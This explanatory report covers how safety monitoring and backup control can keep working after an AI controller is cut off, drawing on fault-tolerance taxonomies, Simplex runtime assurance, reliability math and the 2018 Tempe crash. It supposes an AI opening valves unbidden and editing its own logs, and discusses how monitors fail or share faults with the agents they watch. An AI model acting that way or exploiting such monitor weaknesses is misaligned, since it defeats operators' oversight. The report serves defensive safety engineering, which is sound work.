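# Keeping AI Safety Monitoring Running When the Systems It Watches Are Isolated

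## What it means for monitoring to survive the isolation of an AI system

Safety monitoring survives the isolation of an AI system if people can still see, limit and record a process after they cut off the AI that was helping to run it. For example, an AI system at a chemical plant might read the sensors, set the valves and supply the control room dashboard. If it starts opening valves without being told to, the operator can revoke its credentials and unplug its network connection, and the valves stop moving. But the dashboard also goes dark, because its temperature readings came through the software the operator disconnected, so no one in the control room can tell how hot the reactor still is.

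In this plant the AI is the *primary system*, which does the work and which someone may have to cut off. The *monitoring layer* is all the sensors, software, records and people that observe the primary system and the process and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. *Isolation* means cutting a system's connections, credentials, power or authority to act. The operator isolated the AI correctly, but engineers had made a mistake when they designed the plant by running the monitoring layer through the primary system. No single discipline studies how to avoid that mistake, so the vocabulary comes from car makers, the oil and gas industry, network defenders and, more recently, researchers who build controls around AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions).

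### What a system does after a fault

Engineers classify systems by their behaviour after a fault, but they do not agree on the labels. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) surveys the definitions in use, finds them overlapping and sometimes contradictory, and proposes a stricter set. It defines a *safe state* as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, the value o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state.

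A *fail-safe* system has o(f) = 0, which means it stops, and stopping harms no one. When the cable that works a railway semaphore breaks, the arm returns to the danger position and trains halt. A *fail-silent* system gives no output after a fault, so it cannot pass wrong values on to its neighbours. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) puts partial driving automation in this category because the driver supervises the car at all times and takes over when the automation stops.

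A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault. The same paper requires this of highly automated cars because their occupants may not intervene at once. Such a car needs redundant steering, brakes and sensors to keep going until it reaches a safe state. Sources disagree about how much function must survive. Stolte and colleagues require full normal performance and call anything less *fail-degraded*, as when a car with a damaged engine continues at reduced speed. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) requires the same level of safety after a specified number of faults. Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite on real-time systems, requires only a minimal level of service. His looser definition suits monitoring better, because control room operators with half their sensors and a slow log can still establish whether the reactor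 is overheating.

*Fail-open* and *fail-closed* describe what happens when a check stops working. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, and one that stays locked fails closed. For an AI agent, the check is usually a program that must approve an action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on monitors for agents, defines fail-open as permitting an operation without a usable verdict, and fail-closed as choosing a preventive fallback instead. It also separates monitors that receive a report of an action from monitors that hold the action back while they evaluate it. Only the second kind can fail closed, because a monitor that receives a report after a valve has moved cannot block the movement, however it is configured.

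*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each of the agent's tool requests, computes the state the request would lead to, and blocks the request if that state breaks a rule. The agent then receives feedback and can try something else.

In the plant from the opening example, the AI's power to act should fail closed, while the monitoring layer should be fail-operational. These requirements are compatible because one part of a system can stop while the whole keeps working. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with two electric steering motors. When motor A develops a fault, it applies no torque, which makes it fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational.

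In this taxonomy, a label such as fail-operational holds only for particular combinations of faults, and a single combination that the designers overlooked makes the label false for the system as a whole. A vendor's claim that a monitoring product is fail-operational therefore means little without a list of the faults it covers. The most important fault on that list here is the sudden and complete loss of the primary system.

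A system can fail closed without blocking every action. Refusing an AI's request to open a cooling valve, for example, may be dangerous. When a diagnostic agent's checks fail, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting it keep observing without acting, allowing it only to reduce output, or requiring it to pass the decision to someone else.

### Three kinds of isolation

Operators cut systems off for different reasons, and the reason determines what they can still trust afterwards.

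If operators suspect the AI itself, they cut it off from the outside world, though they may leave it running to study it. From then on, its reports, logs and explanations are all doubtful, so the monitoring layer has to work from evidence the AI did not produce.

A site can also cut itself off from outside networks while its own AI is working normally. A water or power company that expects an attack can disconnect its control equipment from the internet, its suppliers and its own offices, and keep serving customers. Several governments published joint advice on this in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) guides operators through identifying their vital systems and creating and testing an isolation plan, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* presents physical isolation as a way to keep essential services going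 during a crisis. NCSC New Zealand's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) explains that isolation is needed because state-backed attackers place themselves inside such networks ahead of a conflict. Isolation can disable any part of the monitoring that depends on the disconnected networks, such as a dashboard in a vendor's cloud or an alarm sent by office email. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, concludes that local safety-critical protection must remain available when central monitoring and remote services are not.

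Lastly, a fault such as a processor crash or a burned-out power supply can remove a controller that nobody suspected or chose to disconnect. The logs can still be trusted and the outside links still work, but nothing is controlling the process, and a simpler backup controller may have to take over within moments.

These cases overlap. In the opening example, the operator who cut off a suspect AI also deprived the plant of a controller, and so had two problems at once.

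### The work that remains after the cut

A kill switch, which some bills would require, ends the AI's authority to act. Four jobs remain after that.

Someone has to check that the isolation holds. Revoking a password does not isolate the AI if it has a second one, or if a maintenance line still connects it to the valves. The check also has to be fast. One of the safety constraints for AI systems in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that people or tools detect a problem and intervene faster than the AI can carry out any safety-relevant action.

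The process also has to stay within its limits. Process engineers solved a version of this problem long before AI. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If its valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow, so the designers add a protection system with a level sensor, a logic unit and a shutdown valve. Because the protection system shares no parts with the control system, it can stop the filling even when the control system caused the problem.

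The third job is to preserve the record. Stopping an agent does not undo any edits it has already made to a log. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on interrupting AI agents, notes that logs the agent could edit remain vulnerable after the stop, while an isolated copy can survive the failure of both the AI and the mechanism meant to stop it.

Then someone must decide whether and how to reconnect. Some of the automotive authors whom Stolte and colleagues review hold that a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until somebody takes a further step, such as an external reset. It should not restart itself just because the fault seems to have gone away. For AI systems, this step may be large. If earlier safety assessments relied on a compromised tool or contaminated data and losses followed, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would have the operators discard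 those assessments, repeat them on independent criteria and correct every deployment decision based on them.

### The one-way dependency

A single design rule serves all four jobs. The primary system may not act without the monitoring layer, which must itself need nothing from the primary system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* supports both parts of this rule. It requires monitoring tools that are set up and maintained independently of the system under evaluation. It also forbids any dependency that would prevent an emergency shutdown or a rollback. If one arises, the AI may take no further safety-relevant action until the operators have restored the ability to stop it. These requirements come from a hazard analysis and are supported by the paper's reasoning rather than by trials.

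The monitoring layer may use what the primary system provides, such as its logs or stated reasons, as long as it can work without them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests looking for warning signs from outside the agent, such as a change in how often it calls its tools, because these could be more reliable than the agent's own reports alone.

With two systems that can each be up or down, the rule has four cases to cover.

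| Primary system | Monitoring layer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Normal work, with every safety-relevant action subject to a check |
| Up | Down | The primary loses its authority to act until monitoring returns |
| Down | Up | Monitoring continues on its own sensors, power and network |
| Down | Down | Local protection and people on site hold the process safe; the primary stays off until monitoring returns |

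The plant in the opening example was built for the top row. The operator tried to move it to the third row, but it ended up in the fourth.

Managers are most tempted to run the primary while monitoring is down, because production continues and nothing looks wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand give figures for a comparable choice. Their protection system has two redundant channels, each of which develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and a repair takes a month. If the crew disconnects both channels for the repair while the plant keeps running, the repairs alone leave the plant unprotected 0.146% of the time. If the crew removes only the faulty channel, the figure falls to about 0.004%. If the plant stops during repairs, they add no unprotected time, since a stopped plant has nothing to protect against. The one-way dependency is equivalent to stopping the plant for every repair.

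The main argument against the rule is that monitor failures also stop the primary, so a monitor that is down 1% of the time takes the primary down for at least that long. Operators who lose production to an unreliable monitor will look for a way to bypass it, and a bypass turns fail-closed into fail-open without anyone having decided to make that change. In some processes, stopping is itself dangerous because the AI was keeping something in balance, so the rule is safe there only with a backup controller. The rule therefore requires a very reliable monitor, and how reliable a monitor can be can partly be calculated. A more basic difficulty is that each side has to find out whether the other is working.

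### Why silence is ambiguous

The usual tool is a *heartbeat*, a short message that one system sends to another at fixed intervals, say once a second. If five seconds pass without one, the receiver treats the sender as lost. But the monitor may have crashed, or it may still be running while a cut cable blocks its messages. The receiver gets no message in either case, so no program at the receiving end can distinguish a crashed monitor from a broken link. Sending a query does not help, because the query and the answer need the same cable. Waiting longer rules out a slow link, but it also lets the primary act unwatched for longer.

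If the monitor's heartbeat stops, the AI should lose its ability to act, whether the monitor has crashed or its cable has been cut. This response is right in both cases because a crashed monitor cannot detect what the AI does and a disconnected monitor cannot prevent it. The drawback is that the AI halts needlessly whenever only the cable has failed. The halt should also not depend on the AI's cooperation. A relay between the AI and the valves can enforce it by passing commands only while heartbeats keep arriving.

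When the primary AI's heartbeat signal stops, the monitoring layer should assume that the AI may well still be acting. If it assumed the AI had stopped, it could start the backup controller while the AI was still moving the same valves. To check whether the AI has stopped, the monitoring layer needs evidence that does not travel over the AI's own link, such as readings from a position sensor on each valve, the traffic at the network switch or the power that the AI's servers draw.

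A second cable on a different route helps distinguish a failed monitor from a failed link. If heartbeats arrive on only one route, the monitor is running and the other link has failed. If they stop on both, either the monitor or both links may have failed. The more the two routes have in common, the harder it is to rule out a failure of both links.

A heartbeat also doesn't prove that a monitor is still observing the system it watches. Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, describes similar failures of a pressure sensor. A broken cable is evident because equipment checks the cable and raises an alarm, but a plugged tube between the sensor and the vessel is hidden because the sensor stays powered and connected even though it no longer measures the pressure. A monitor in the same condition can send normal heartbeats for months.

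### When two monitors fail together

Adding a second monitor is the obvious way to guard against an unreliable one, but how much it helps depends on *common-cause failure*, in which one event, such as the loss of a shared network or power supply, disables several parts that the designers expected to fail separately. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, observe that the topic still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis, but engineers have a standard way to model it. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from a shared cause that also disables its partners, and that the rest are independent.

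Let each of two monitoring channels be unavailable a fraction q of the time. Then, approximately,

P(both down) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the independent part is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.108%, or about nine and a half hours a year. If the channels were fully independent, the total would be 0.01² = 0.01%, or less than one hour a year.

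The figure for independent failures is too low, for a reason explained in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using FTA*. When a crew tests both channels on the same day, both are most likely to be in a failed state towards the end of the same interval between tests, and multiplying their average failure probabilities doesn't account for this. The correct value is a third higher, about 0.013%. The figure for shared failures doesn't change, so the total rises only from 0.108% to 0.111%.

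Adding a third channel with the same β lowers the total only to about 0.100%, because extra channels cannot reduce the shared 0.1%. If one of two channels is down, the probability that the other is also down is about 11%, compared with 1% if they failed independently. This is the probability that matters at the moment of an isolation.

The result therefore depends heavily on β. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical for hidden dangerous failures, but estimates from field data are higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For the monitoring parts (gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters), they suggest 15%. Using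 15% in the example above increases the proportion of time that both channels are unavailable to 0.157%. The installations varied a great deal, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so these averages are a starting point for any particular plant.

Shared failures are harder to avoid when the monitor is itself an AI model rather than a valve or detector. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that AI monitors inherit the reliability limits of the agents they supervise, and it lists designing monitors that fail independently of those agents as a key challenge. If the agent and its monitor run on the same model, an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. Adding a second copy of that model would not help, and a β of 10% looks too low.

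### Faults that wait

Two monitors can fail at once from a common cause, and a monitor can also fail long before anyone needs it. A *latent fault* stays unnoticed in a standby or monitoring part until the part has to work, like the plugged tube on the pressure sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand separate downtime that operators know about from downtime they do not, and latent faults account for the unknown downtime.

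The average size of this hidden downtime follows from two quantities, the rate λ at which undetected faults occur and the interval τ between tests. Shortly after a test the monitor almost certainly works. The probability that it has failed then climbs roughly in a straight line, reaching λτ just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

average unavailability = λτ / 2

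A hidden fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. This approximation works while λτ is below about 0.1.

Suppose a monitor develops one undetected fault per 100,000 hours (more than eleven years). If it is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, its average unavailability is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4%. The monitor would not respond for about sixteen days a year, and nobody would know which days. Testing the same hardware every month, or every 730 hours, reduces the unavailability to 0.37%, about 32 hours a year.

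Testing a monitor more often can reduce downtime more than adding a second one. Two of these monitors with yearly tests and a β of 0.1 are both down at once about 0.65% of the time, while one monitor with monthly tests is down 0.37% of the time. However, a two-hour test each month takes the monitor offline for 24 hours a year, which adds 0.27 percentage points unless the primary system is stopped during the test.

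The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and that repair leaves the monitor as good as new. The first assumption would have failed in the opening example. A technician could have checked the dashboard every month with the AI connected and seen the right temperature each time. The fault was that the dashboard depended on the AI, and the only test that could have exposed it was to disconnect the AI on a quiet day and look at the screen.

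## Learned controllers with a verified backup: the Simplex design

When stopping is dangerous, as with a drone in flight, a backup controller has to take over at once, and a monitor has to decide when. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed the best-known design for this, the *Simplex* architecture, in 1994, originally so that engineers could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" made the general case for it. Engineers also call designs of this kind *runtime assurance*, because they rely on checks while the system runs instead of advance proof that the main controller is safe.

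A Simplex system pairs an *advanced controller*, which performs well but cannot be fully verified, with a simple, verified backup. In each control cycle, sensors measure the state of the process and both controllers calculate a command. A monitor then predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to. If the backup could still bring the process to safety from that state, the monitor passes on the advanced controller's command; otherwise, it sends the backup's.

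Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this monitor does not have to determine whether a command is correct, which may be impossible. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, so the advanced controller can be a neural network. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal flight software is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the older laws can stabilise.

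### Why the backup should be simple

A designer could instead build several advanced controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of Sha's article, gives the model that Sha used to argue against this. The failure rate of a program rises with its complexity C and falls with the effort E that its developers spend on it. Over a fixed period, and in suitable units, the probability that it works is

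R = e^(−C/E)

If a program has complexity 1 and the budget is 10, a single team that spends the whole budget produces a version that works with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If three teams split the budget equally, each version works with probability 74.1%, and a majority vote among them is right only 83.3% of the time. In this model, the majority vote becomes more reliable than the single version once the budget exceeds about 22, but only if the three versions' errors are independent, and Foo notes that no method can guarantee independence.

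Now suppose the designer uses half the budget for a backup with a tenth of the complexity. The backup works with probability e^(−0.1/5), or 98.0%. The other half goes to an advanced controller that works only 81.9% of the time, but the backup can catch many of its failures. These numbers only illustrate the argument, since nobody measures complexity or effort in such units.

### When the monitor has to switch

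The monitor cannot wait until the process reaches its safety limit. Foo compares waiting that long to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can only brake, at 6 m/s². The brakes act 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers the switch to the backup.

distance covered during the delay = 20 × 0.2 = 4 m

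braking distance = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the vehicle is at least 37.3 m from the obstacle. If it switches at 36 m, when the vehicle has not hit anything and every reading may look normal, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. If it switches at 30 m, the vehicle will hit it at 9.4 m/s.

The threshold is vt + v²/2a for speed v, delay t and braking rate a. With the same brakes and delay, it is 10.3 m at 10 m/s and 81 m at 30 m/s. The *recoverable region* is the set of combinations of distance and speed from which the vehicle can still stop, and the threshold is its boundary.

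Any error in the monitor's assumptions moves this edge. The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Monitor must switch at |
|---|---|
| None | 37.3 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s | 43.3 m |
| Monitor checks only every 0.1 s | 39.3 m |
| Distance sensor may read 1.5 m too far | 38.8 m |
| True speed may be 1 m/s above the reading | 41.0 m |
| Network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 39.4 m |
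| Wet road cuts braking to 4 m/s² | 54.0 m |
| All of these together | 79.6 m |

Allowing for everything in the table more than doubles the threshold, so the backup brakes for obstacles the network could easily have steered around.

*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) works through an example in which the monitor checks the position only once a second. A dot moves at 1 m/s towards a wall 50 m from its starting point and needs 3.5 m to stop. At 45 m, the monitor predicts that the dot will be at 46 m at the next check. The dot could still stop at 49.5 m, so the advanced controller keeps control. At 46 m, the predicted position is 47 m, and a stop from there would end at 50.5 m, beyond the wall. The monitor therefore switches to the backup controller immediately, while the dot is still 4 m from the wall. A monitor that compared only the current distance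 with the stopping distance would switch one second later, at 47 m, when the dot could no longer stop in time.

The wet road causes the largest single change in the table. Unlike a software fault, it changes how the vehicle itself behaves, as a worn brake does. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. The backup's software may still be correct, but its proof no longer applies to the changed vehicle, so the monitor also has to check the conditions that the proof assumed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include an "environmental guard" for this in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems with machine learning are safe, alongside guards for the health and behaviour of the learned component.

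### Regions with more than two variables

Most machines have more variables than distance and speed, so engineers need a general way to find the recoverable region. They often use a *Lyapunov function*, a single number calculated from the state that works like height in a bowl. Under the backup the state always moves downhill, so if it starts inside the bowl it stays inside and settles at the bottom. For many systems the bowl's rim is an ellipsoid, which engineers write as

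xᵀPx < 1

where x is the list of state variables, measured from the point of balance, and P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. Software can search for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the process's limits.

This method needs a mathematical model of the process. Foo notes that chemical plants typically lack a precise one, so their engineers may have to determine the region by experiment. Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe that Lyapunov functions are not easy to find for feedback systems that contain learned controllers. Sha's design partly avoids this difficulty because it needs a Lyapunov function only for the simple backup.

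### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built the design into two machines, with neural networks as the advanced controllers. In each machine, all the software ran on one chip under a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software directly on the hardware that divides it between separate operating systems. The network ran under Linux in a domain the designers treated as untrusted. The monitor and backup ran in a second, protected domain, which also operated the motors and the sensors that the monitor and backup relied on. The network could only receive measurements from the protected domain and send back proposed commands.

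The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that pivots at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. The small network had 769 adjustable parameters and had learned to balance the rod in simulation. The backup was a classical controller that multiplied each deviation from balance by a fixed gain. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated xᵀPx, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It also checked that a fresh command had arrived from Linux, so these commands also served as a heartbeat.

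The team then pushed the pendulum. The network's response drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the backup, which brought the rod back near balance before the network resumed control.

Deciding whether to switch took very little time. Over 10,000 samples, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and running the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4, so nearly all the delay in a switch comes from waiting for the next cycle. The slowest step was the round trip through Linux and the network, which took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest measured trip met the 4-millisecond deadline by about 0.02 milliseconds, and slower trips may still occur. If a trip misses the deadline, the monitor should detect the stale command and switch.

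The pendulum's monitor omitted the standard design's prediction step and tested only the current state, so in principle a single bad command could have carried the rod beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed to recover, though they say sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

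The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that had to drive down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its backup worked in three zones, which the team set by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and stopped it in the innermost zone.

The team tried three kinds of trouble:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s and pointed it at a wall. The zones slowed the rover and it stopped short of the wall.
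- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The backup triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds that the laser scanner takes for one reading.
- They simulated an attack over the internet that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the backup capped its speed whenever it came too close to a wall. It reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

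The team had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the fact that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But that limit depended on the network, which is the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still got through, but at 2 m/s the team's justification for its protection against the side walls no longer held.

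The two machines also differ in what an observer could see after an isolation. The pendulum's logging and telemetry ran in the protected domain, so its display would keep working if the network were lost. The rover's internet connection, which carried the data for remote viewing, belonged to the untrusted domain. If an operator shut that domain down, the rover would remain safe from collisions, but remote viewers would probably stop receiving data, as in the chemical plant.

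Nesti and colleagues show that the design works on real hardware at useful speeds. They illustrate each fault with a recorded run but give no failure rates over repeated trials. They also report no test in which Linux crashed outright. Three of the seven authors declare ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

### What the two sides still share

A hypervisor stops a crash or break-in on the Linux side from spreading to the backup, as long as the hypervisor has no flaws. If the chip overheats or loses power, the network, the monitor and the backup all stop together, a common-cause failure that neither the hypervisor nor any other software can prevent.

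A designer can separate the backup further from the learned controller. Many chips, including the one in both machines, contain several kinds of processor and *programmable logic*, circuits that engineers can configure for one task. Sha's group worked on placing the verified controller in such logic, which makes it immune to faults in the operating system. A second chip on its own board gives more protection because it can have its own power supply and cooling. Nesti and colleagues object that separate boards duplicate hardware, and a small robot may lack the room, weight allowance or power for it.

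Nuclear plants separate safety from control most strictly. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires safety systems that are completely separate from the control systems and as isolated from them as possible.

| Where the backup runs | What it can survive | What it still shares with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip, under a hypervisor | A crash or break-in on the AI's side | Hypervisor, chip, power, heat and usually sensors |
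| Own processor or logic on the same chip | Also a fault in the hypervisor, if it does not depend on it | Chip, power, heat and usually sensors |
| Separate chip on its own board | Also the failure of the AI's chip | Power, cooling and sensors, unless the designer duplicates them |
| Completely separate safety system | Also the loss of the AI's sensors and power | The site and the process itself |

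When a controller is far from the machine it controls, the link between them can also fail. Crenshaw describes a laboratory model of a submarine with four redundant control systems, each with an advanced and a simple controller. Its designers put another basic controller next to the unit that chooses between commands, so that the capsule would stay under control even if the connection to all four systems broke. An AI in a distant data centre needs the same arrangement, with the last backup on the machine's side of the link.

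Sensors are the hardest part to separate. The rover's monitor and its network both used distances from the same laser scanner, and Nesti and colleagues advise adding a separate check for sensor faults. Crenshaw says an early Simplex pendulum could not have stayed upright with a faulty sensor. She addressed a similar problem in a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided because the camera software misjudged their positions. Her redesigned software reports a confidence level for each position, and the system stops any car whose position is too uncertain.

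Machines that must interpret sensor data present a further problem. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for an autonomous car cannot simultaneously be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions and tolerant enough to avoid needless braking. In snow, a simple monitor that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle, while one that reacts to them will brake for snowflakes. Distinguishing a motorcycle from snow takes complex software, which the designer wanted to keep out of the monitor.

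In their alternative, the main controller finds the evidence. It selects laser readings that show a clear path and submits them with its proposed action. The scanner signs each reading so that the controller cannot forge one, and the monitor only has to check that the readings cover the path densely enough. This suits a monitor that must block unsafe actions. It helps less after an isolation, because a disconnected AI submits no evidence and the backup must rely on what it can sense itself.

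### Giving control back

Once the backup has steadied the process, the monitor has to determine when the advanced controller may resume. If the threshold is the same in both directions, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. The backup would bring the pendulum just inside the threshold, the network would push it out again, and the monitor would switch back to the backup. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

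They prevent this by having the monitor remove the network when the index reaches 1 and restore it only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum must return to within about 32% of the distance at which the switch occurred, measured in the same direction. The gap between the two thresholds gives the network room to work before it can trigger another switch. A lower return threshold widens the gap but leaves the slower backup in control for longer.

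The speed caps end automatically when the rover leaves the outer zones. After an emergency stop, which is more serious, a human operator has to acknowledge the event before the network can drive again.

The index describes only the pendulum, so a value of 0.1 shows that the rod is nearly upright but not why the network failed. Automatic return is reasonable after a chance push, but if an attacker has altered the network, it gives the attacker control of the machine again every time the backup succeeds. A designer can limit this by counting the switches and locking out a controller that, for example, has lost control three times in an hour. If operators suspect the AI itself, they have to investigate and repair it before returning control to it, which is a larger task for connected computer systems than for a pendulum.

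### Agents without a recoverable region

The main objection to applying Simplex more widely is that its guarantee requires a known recoverable region. Engineers can use physics to calculate this region for a robot, but nothing comparable exists for an AI agent that answers email, edits files and runs programs. The agent's state includes every account it can reach and everyone who has read its messages, and no equation predicts the effects of its next command.

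Often there is no adequate backup either. Braking can make a vehicle safe, but nothing can recall a confidential file that an agent has sent to a stranger, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Crenshaw's own account of Simplex supports this objection. She writes that the design fits only problems that divide into a minimal set of functions that guarantees safety and a further set of desired functions, and she calls it "useless" for problems that don't divide this way.

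Sha's examples suggest a partial answer, because some involve components that nobody could model. In one, a hospital patient controls a morphine pump. No one can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A cap on the dose can make it safe without anyone having to predict when the patient will press the button.

Another example is a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. Sha lets it rearrange the items in a list but gives it no means of adding, changing or deleting any. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The guarantee of a correctly sorted list holds for any sorting program, and Sha notes that it would hold even if a human did the sorting.

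Designers can set similar limits for an agent, and some of these limits must allow for the time it takes to stop the agent, just as the vehicle's limit allows for braking distance. Suppose an agent pays invoices at up to $200 a minute, its employer can absorb a loss of $10,000, and revoking its credentials takes ten minutes. The agent could spend another $2,000 during the delay, so the monitor must start the revocation once unverified payments reach $8,000. This requires only that every payment pass through a gateway that the agent cannot bypass, like the monitor described earlier that suspends each tool request until it has checked the result.

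This protects only the employer's money. The agent could still send the customer list to a competitor, since that requires no payment. Crenshaw says Simplex can protect only the properties that a system can monitor, and is also limited by "developer paranoia", meaning the faults its designers thought to anticipate. That list is short for a pendulum but has no obvious end for an agent with access to a company's computers, where a series of permitted actions can still add up to harm. Sha's sorting example avoids this problem because a program can check the whole result, which is rarely possible for the work people give agents.

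Limits on actions also don't determine what should run after the monitor removes the agent. The company that pays invoices can leave them in a queue until a clerk deals with them. An ambulance service that uses an agent to dispatch its vehicles cannot let calls wait, so it cannot safely cut the agent off until a simpler program or a trained dispatcher is ready to take over.

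## Driverless cars that lost supervision or misread a crash

A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so if an operator simply switched off its driving software, it would keep rolling towards whatever was ahead. Braking hard in the lane is better, but it may leave the car on a level crossing or just past a blind bend. Developers therefore plan a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, a way to stop the car in an acceptable place when the automation can no longer drive normally. The state the car ends in is a *minimal risk condition*. In a 2018 executive order, Arizona's governor described this condition as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, that a car with nobody inside reaches after its driving system fails.

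The manoeuvre does the same job as the backup in the Simplex design, but it needs much more information than a pendulum's backup. The car has to detect where the road ends, what is coming up behind it and whether anything is touching it. Developers can leave part of this to people in the driver's seat or at a remote centre, but that works only if those people are paying attention and have time to respond.

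### Tempe, 2018: the second braking system was off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

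| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Lidar (a laser scanner) detects her, and the software labels her an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The label changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The label returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
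| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The label changes to bicycle, directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The supervisor turns the steering wheel |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane, as she walked steadily across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was outside a crosswalk.

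The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they suppressed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the supervisor was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the supervisor when the second began. Afterwards, the software would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

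By then the software could do little within the limits Uber had set. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from 43 mph at Uber's maximum braking rate of 7 m/s² takes at least 26.6 metres, so the car could no longer stop in time. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under both limits, braking immediately would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

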